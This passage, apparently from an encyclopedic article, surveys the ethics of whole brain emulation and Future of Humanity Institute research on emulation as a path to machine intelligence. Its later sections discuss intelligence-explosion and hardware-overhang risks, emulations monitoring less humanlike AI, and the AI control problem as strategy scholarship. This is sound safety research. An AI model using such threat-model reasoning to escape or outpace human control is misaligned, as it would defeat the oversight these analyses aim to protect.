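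Bradley and Saad focus mainly on the wrongs people could do to Emma while making her safe. But in their story the company had also used trial and error to fix faults in its earlier emulations, so monkeys may have gone through something similar. Under the principle of analogy, each failed version of an animal emulation would deserve protection, not only the finished one. In a draft paper, the neuroscientist Randal Koene (2025) also lists the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection among the field's ethical issues.

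### Human emulations

Sandberg expects the law to eventually recognise emulations as persons if they behave like humans. He compares a scan that destroys the brain to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A volunteer can consent to that risk for herself, but she is also deciding for the emulation. Chomanski stresses that nobody can ask an emulation in advance whether it accepts a life of dependence on its makers. The volunteer's consent covers the emulation only if the two are the same person, in which case she could also have arranged for its protection before the scan.

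Early scans might produce emulated people with brain damage. Sandberg argues that if doctors may not let a biological patient in the same condition die, researchers may not switch off the emulation. Researchers could end up with many such "patients" that use a lot of resources, have no realistic chance of a cure and contribute nothing to improving the technology. Some might have lives not worth living, or be unable to say what they want. Storing them until a treatment exists would avoid killing them or prolonging their distress, but Sandberg leaves open whether researchers may store someone indefinitely.

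An emulation could run much faster or slower than a human brain. Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed that where the length of an experience matters morally, its subjective length should count. They gave the example of an upload sentenced to four years in prison. If it runs 1,000 times faster than a human, four calendar years would feel like 4,000 years, whereas four subjective years would pass in about a day and a half. At that speed, a one-minute delay in relieving its pain would feel like almost 17 hours.

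Sandberg asked whether emulations should have a right to live in real time, so that they can take part in the rest of society. The answer doesn't depend only on subjective time, because an emulation slowed to a thousandth of human speed loses none of its experience, but its biological friends age a year for about every nine hours it lives through.

**Privacy and ownership.** Anyone with access to an emulation's computer could read, change, erase or secretly copy it. Sandberg proposed strict privacy protection. He also proposed that the law protect the hardware, which is in a sense the emulation's body, or that the emulation own it. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines are possible safeguards. Chomanski replies that the people who enforce these rules would be no more trustworthy than those who build emulations. He would rather let emulations pay competing protection agencies, or choose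 their citizenship, so that they could leave a bad protector. But most emulations could afford neither their hardware nor an agency at the subsistence pay that Hanson forecasts.

It is also unclear who would own the scan. Sandberg cites a Californian ruling that a patient had no property rights in cells taken from his body and turned into profitable products. If courts treated scans the same way, a company could own the file it uses to start new copies of a person, and that person's consent to the first copy would offer later ones little protection. Courts and lawmakers would also have to decide whether a contract or a marriage binds every copy, whether each copy is guilty of crimes committed before the copying, and how to stop people from winning elections by copying themselves.

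### Whether ending a copy is a death

Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad because it may involve suffering and always brings an irreversible end to experience and identity. With emulations, these harms can occur separately. If someone destroys an emulation and restores it from a backup, it loses only its memories since the backup, which Sandberg calls a partial death and considers less bad.

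In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that deleting the last copy of an emulated person should count as murder because it deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experience. Ending the short-lived copies of Hanson's plumber is not murder by that test, because one copy survives each day. But this test covers only what other people lose. When a copy ends after a two-hour job, the plumber loses two hours of memory if all the copies are one person, but the copy loses its whole future if they are separate people.

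Michael Cerullo of the Brain Preservation Foundation proposed in 2015 that identity can branch, so that every copy continues the original person. On this view, the plumber of that morning survives, but the surviving copy does not continue what the others experienced after they split. The loss from deleting a copy therefore grows with the time it has lived apart. Deleting one after 20 years would destroy a marriage, friendships and skills that no other copy shares, even if a thousand copies remained.

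Sandberg also left open whether an emulation may volunteer for a painful or fatal experiment on the understanding that a backup will replace it. Restoring the backup would preserve most of the emulation's life, but it wouldn't undo the pain the deleted copy felt.

### Surviving indefinitely through backups

In the short report *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) asked how many copies a person would need to have a chance of surviving for ever, assuming that the person survives as long as at least one copy does. The report is dated 6 June 2012, and Stuart Armstrong was a research fellow at FHI.

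If each copy independently has probability m of dying in a given period, all n copies die in the same period with probability mⁿ. Any survivors replace the lost copies before the next period. No fixed number of copies is enough to ensure indefinite survival. With two copies and m = 0.1, the risk of losing both is 1% per period, so the chance that any copies remain halves about every 69 periods and tends to zero.

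The number of copies therefore has to grow. If there are n(t) copies in period t, the chance of surviving for ever is the product over all periods of

1 − m^n(t)

As long as every factor is above zero, the product is positive exactly when the extinction risks m^n(t) add up to a finite sum. Growth of one copy per period easily achieves this, but Sandberg and Armstrong showed that logarithmic growth can be enough. If n(t) is the logarithm of t to base a, then

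m^n(t) = t^(−b), where b = ln(1/m) ÷ ln a

The sum of these terms is finite only if b is greater than 1, which requires a to be less than 1/m. For the natural logarithm, a is about 2.718, so m must be below about 0.37. If copies die more often than that, the number of copies must grow faster, for instance as twice the natural logarithm.

If m = 0.1 and n(t) = ln t, then b is about 2.3. The count has to start at period 3, because ln t is less than one copy in periods 1 and 2. Rounding up gives two copies in period 3, three from period 8 and 14 after a million periods, when the chance of losing them all in one period is one in 100 trillion. Multiplying the chances of surviving each period gives about a 93% chance of surviving for ever, and most of the risk falls in periods 3 to 7.

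Sandberg and Armstrong miscalculated how fast the survivors must copy themselves. They multiplied the copying rate by the proportion of copies destroyed instead of the proportion that survives. When a tenth of the copies are destroyed (m = 0.1), their formula tends towards ten copies per survivor in each period, but the correct figure is about 1.11, counting the survivor itself. The error does not affect the main result, and at the corrected rate the scheme requires much less copying.

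The assumption that copies fail independently matters far more. If half the copies always live or die together, that half counts as one copy, and it takes 26 copies to match the safety of 14 independent ones, which is still manageable. But if a single event can destroy every copy, and its probability never falls towards zero, no number of copies makes indefinite survival possible. A shared risk of one in a million per period leaves at most a 37% chance of lasting a million periods, and less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting ten million.

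Sandberg and Armstrong expected shared risks to dominate in practice. Copies might orbit the same unstable star, for example, or a large collection of backups might attract terrorists. Once the chance of losing every copy to separate accidents is smaller than the chance of a common disaster, further backups add almost no protection. The system that detects and replaces lost copies can also fail, so they recommended several independent systems, whose number should itself grow logarithmically.

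## Emulation as a path to machine intelligence

Emulation gave FHI a way to forecast machine intelligence without a theory of how intelligence works. If emulation is possible, and scanners and computers keep improving, human-level machine intelligence will eventually arrive even if AI programmers make no progress. In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Sandberg described this as a time limit on AI. He and others later asked whether emulation or programmed AI would come first, how sudden the change would be, and whether anyone should try to alter the order.

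### The hardware overhang

On 6 October 2010 Shulman and Sandberg gave a talk at a European conference on computing and philosophy in Munich, and they wrote it up as *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010). They examined a forecast that several AI researchers had made in some form. Sandberg set it out the next day in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010). According to the forecast, computers as powerful as a human brain would be cheap by about 2040, and human-level AI would follow within 30 years. That AI would then do the research that improves AI, causing an intelligence explosion, or rapid growth in machine ability, by 2070.

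Critics usually dispute the second step, because having fast computers doesn't mean knowing how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg found that the link between hardware and AI performance was weak in many fields, though better hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Progress might therefore depend on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence. If so, 10,000 researchers would probably not achieve more in one year than 1,000 could in ten.

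Whether hardware or software arrives last affects both the date of the intelligence explosion and how sudden it would be. If hardware arrives last, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They can't run many more copies until computers get cheaper, so the explosion comes early and at first grows only as fast as hardware improves. If software arrives last, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, and the makers will have more computing power than the first program needs, which is called a hardware overhang. They can immediately run many copies or much faster ones, so the explosion comes late and is sudden.

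Suppose a project can first afford the hardware for one human-level program in 2040, its budget stays the same, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years. If the software is ready in 2040, the project can run one copy that year, two in 2042 and 1,024 in 2060. If the software isn't ready until 2060, the project can run 1,024 copies immediately, and society has had no time to adjust.

Sandberg thought a late breakthrough would be dangerous. After years of disappointing results, most societies would be unprepared. The developers would have little time to make the AI docile, and the advantage of being first would tempt them to compromise on safety. He considered slowing hardware progress but doubted that anyone would want to. Another option was to put more work into scanning and neuroscience so that emulation arrived while computing power was still scarce.

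Sandberg warned that if scanners and computers were ready before anyone could turn a scan into a working model, hardware would keep improving during the delay. A late breakthrough in neuroscience would then create an overhang, with more computing power available than emulation needed. Emulation research might also give AI programmers the insights they lacked. Sandberg thought that would be relatively good, because AI would then arrive early, with little hardware to spare.

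The argument depends on the assumption that running the first human-level AI takes nearly all the hardware its makers can afford. This doesn't fit the AI that developers have since built, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, while running the model takes about two for each token it produces. Computers that train a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days could therefore produce about 45 trillion tokens in the next 90, enough to run about 580,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

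The real number would be lower, since computers generate text less efficiently than they train on it, and a model may need to generate a lot of text to solve a hard problem. But a company that had no spare hardware during training would still start with many copies, so early AI need not be gradual. Sandberg's reasoning fits emulation better, because a scan replaces most of the training, and a project could therefore produce its first emulation with only enough hardware to run that one.

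Sandberg also assumed that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to its hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* describes a different possibility, in which AI systems improve rapidly without new chips by finding better algorithms and training methods. Sandberg's own evidence gave some support to this possibility, since he noted that better software often improved AI more than better hardware did.

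### The case for building emulations first

Anna Salamon and Shulman, both at the Singularity Institute, asked whether emulation would be a safer starting point for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human. Salamon presented their joint work on 4 August 2011 at AGI-11, a conference that Google hosted in Mountain View, California. The conference's *Schedule* (2011) lists the talk as "Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?" in a workshop on the ethics of advanced AGI. The institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, released the recording under a different title (MIRI, 2014).

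The first advantage is that people already know roughly what emulations would want. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon compares designing a powerful AI that would leave human society intact to threading a needle. Emulations would start with human values, for better and worse. In her abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, she adds that existing knowledge of psychology would help people choose whom to scan and design institutions for the copies before the technology was ready.

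Emulations could also make a lead in an arms race more useful. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country. If the leader in a similar race had emulations that ran 1,000 times faster than humans, a four-year lead would give the emulations 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. The emulations could also monitor later, less humanlike AI.

Salamon argued that emulations would be less exposed to the danger posed by faster computers. She cited a joke by Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. An emulation speeds up along with the computer it runs on, so it gains no extra computing power per hour of its own thought. It would therefore be less able to rely on brute force and would have more reason to understand an AI design in depth.

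These benefits partly conflict with Sandberg's reason for hastening emulation. Faster emulations need proportionally more hardware, so the 4,000-year lead requires a hardware overhang. If emulation arrived while computing was scarce, the transition would be gradual, but a four-year lead would allow only about four years of thought. Even with plenty of hardware, the emulations couldn't speed up physical work, such as building equipment, and the lead would end if a rival stole the software.

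Salamon did not think emulation was a stable state, because emulated researchers could design AI faster than biological ones. She also shared Shulman's earlier worry that competition would erode the emulations' human values. Shulman returned to this problem in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012), observing that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were stable, loyal and humane.

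Salamon was least certain that anyone could make emulation come first, because it requires hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, which also help programmers build brain-like AI. She thought neuroscience was the likeliest bottleneck and that more funding might speed it up. If she was right, emulation could arrive with the overhang that Sandberg feared. She concluded only that the strategy was worth investigating. In an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI, but they were a self-selected audience, so the poll is weak support.

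### FHI's turn to AI and its 2011 survey

By the time of Salamon's talk, FHI had begun to make AI a main research subject. Bostrom started a book in 2009 on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. Sandberg recalls that the Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011 was FHI's first conference explicitly about AI, and that participants received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

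The journalist Tom Ough gives a similar account in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg attributes the change to the discovery that the problem of superintelligent AI was deeper than expected, and to a sense that research on human enhancement had become less important. Neither history mentions emulation as the cause.

On 16 January 2011 FHI polled the conference's participants. It defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. Two respondents' answers implied that it would never happen, and three put the eventual chance between 50% and 90%. The other estimates were as follows:

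| Chance that it has arrived | Median year | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028 | 2020 to 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 to 2080 |
| 90% | 2150 | 2100 to 2250 |

Thirty-two people also answered a question about how closely the first such machine would resemble a human brain. Eight chose emulation, 12 a design substantially inspired by biology and 12 a completely artificial one. If the three options were equally popular, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of the time, so the result doesn't show that emulation was the least popular choice. Several respondents named emulating an animal, such as a dog or a monkey, as a milestone that would put human-level machine intelligence within five years.

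Sandberg and Bostrom warned against relying on the survey's results. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on machine intelligence, and some had come in groups that probably shared opinions. Only eight gave AI or robotics as their field. The survey is a useful record of what people around FHI believed at the time, but it is poor evidence about when machine intelligence would arrive or what form it would take.

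### Estimates of timing and danger

Sandberg later tried to calculate when emulation might arrive. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, treated the unknown quantities as random and generated 100,000 scenarios. Each run drew the level of detail that an emulation needs, centred on level 5 of the Roadmap, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then drew a future path for the price of computing, and dates for success in scanning and in neuroscience. Emulation arrives when the last requirement is met:

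arrival = the latest of the dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience

The median arrival date for emulation in the successful runs was 2064, and half of those runs gave dates between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% gave a date before 2040. These figures exclude the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough, so emulation had arrived by 2064 in about 40% of all runs. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

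The results depend heavily on the forecast for computing. With a different set of historical prices, the median moved to 2059, but in 51% of runs hardware never became good enough. When Sandberg replaced the original curve, which levels off, with steady exponential growth, the median moved to 2115. The exponential curve gives a later date because it follows the slower long-term trend instead of the faster progress after 2000.

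Sandberg also calculated how many emulations $1 million would pay for when emulation first became possible. If hardware was the last technology to be ready, the money would pay for one at most. If neuroscience or scanning came last, the number was usually below 1,000 but could reach billions, though he was unsure how much weight to give such extreme cases. There would also be more warning if hardware came last, because people would see working emulations of small animals long before anyone could afford to emulate a human.

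Sandberg's model gives some reason to doubt that emulation would arrive gradually if it arrived early. Runs in which neuroscience or scanning was the last technology to be ready tended to produce emulation earlier than runs in which hardware was last, partly because Sandberg assumed that serious research would start within 30 years. The 2010 argument also treats the computing requirement as fixed, though nobody knows how much computing a brain requires. If it requires much less than expected, emulation could arrive early and still leave a large overhang of computing power. Sandberg described the inputs as his own guesses, so the model is more useful for showing how assumptions interact than for predicting a date.

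In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, submitted in July 2013 and published in April 2014, Sandberg and the computer scientist Peter Eckersley concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggested, less confidently, that it might also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. The two recommendations can conflict, since an overhang builds up if scanners are ready while everyone waits for neuroscience.

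In "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?", Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg thought the risks of emulation would depend heavily on whether people could protect their computers. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processing time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal. A group that could break into other people's machines could run far more copies than its own budget allowed, so scarce hardware would no longer guarantee that the number of emulations grew slowly at first.

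Eckersley and Sandberg's view of openness also depended on security. Publishing the methods and software would make emulation safer if the computers running it were secure, but might make it more dangerous if they were not. Eckersley and Sandberg leaned towards thinking the computers would be secure, so they tentatively recommended open research.

### What *Superintelligence* took from the emulation work

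Bostrom, who co-wrote the Roadmap, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. An early section of the book covers AI and emulation as two routes to superintelligence, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. His article in The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, describes emulation much as the Roadmap does, as a route that requires very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

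The 2010 and 2011 talks probably influenced the book, but this is harder to establish. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of the book's fourteenth chapter, covers the hardware overhang, the inheritance of human values, the front-runner's longer lead and the risk of helping brain-like AI. Shulman, Sandberg and Salamon had discussed all of these. FHI's study group on AGI also discussed drafts of the book. But the same ideas were circulating among a small number of people, so the resemblance doesn't show who took which idea from whom.

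Bostrom was less favourable to emulation than Salamon. He agreed that people understand human behaviour better than an AI's, but noted that they know less about how modified emulations would behave. He added that copying someone's values might require a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to work, and that human nature may not be a good model. A slower transition would be easier to control, he thought, but could leave several powers competing.

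Bostrom also disagreed with Sandberg, who had welcomed the possibility that emulation research would produce early AI. Bostrom expected that before the research produced even a crude emulation, it would lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular person. He considered this one of the worse outcomes, because programmers could build such AI without fully understanding it.

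Successful emulation would probably not remove the risk from AI, since emulations might go on to build it. In a purely hypothetical example, going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. If emulation came first, its arrival might carry a 10% risk and the later arrival of AI a 20% risk, for a combined risk of 28%. But promoting emulation could lead to neuromorphic AI instead. If neuromorphic AI carried a 40% risk, promoting emulation would raise the total risk if the chance of that outcome exceeded one in six.

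Bostrom thought that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on total risk was unclear. The case for promoting emulation is stronger for those who doubt that humans can solve the AI control problem without help and expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time.

### Emulation as a safety strategy since 2023

The leading AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, not brain emulations. Saad (2025) describes progress towards detailed human emulations as modest by comparison. Rapid progress in AI has nonetheless revived interest in Salamon and Shulman's strategy.

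Sandberg and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute chaired a workshop on this strategy near Oxford on 22 and 23 May 2023, with about thirty researchers. According to the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the strategy requires that AGI is not extremely close, that a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and that doing so would not create other serious risks. Participants voted to give three projects grants of $1,000 to $3,000. In May 2024 the Foresight Institute brought 60 experts to a second workshop in Berkeley, where they also discussed cheaper, less exact models and brain-computer interfaces.

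*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also revives the old objection. It accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that researchers would first produce partial ones that AI developers could use. Filling gaps in the data with machine learning would add to the danger, because it could make a model more capable without making it more human.

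This objection is strongest if AI developers still need ideas from the brain. If they can reach human-level AI without those ideas, emulation research would add less to the danger, but it would also have less time to succeed.
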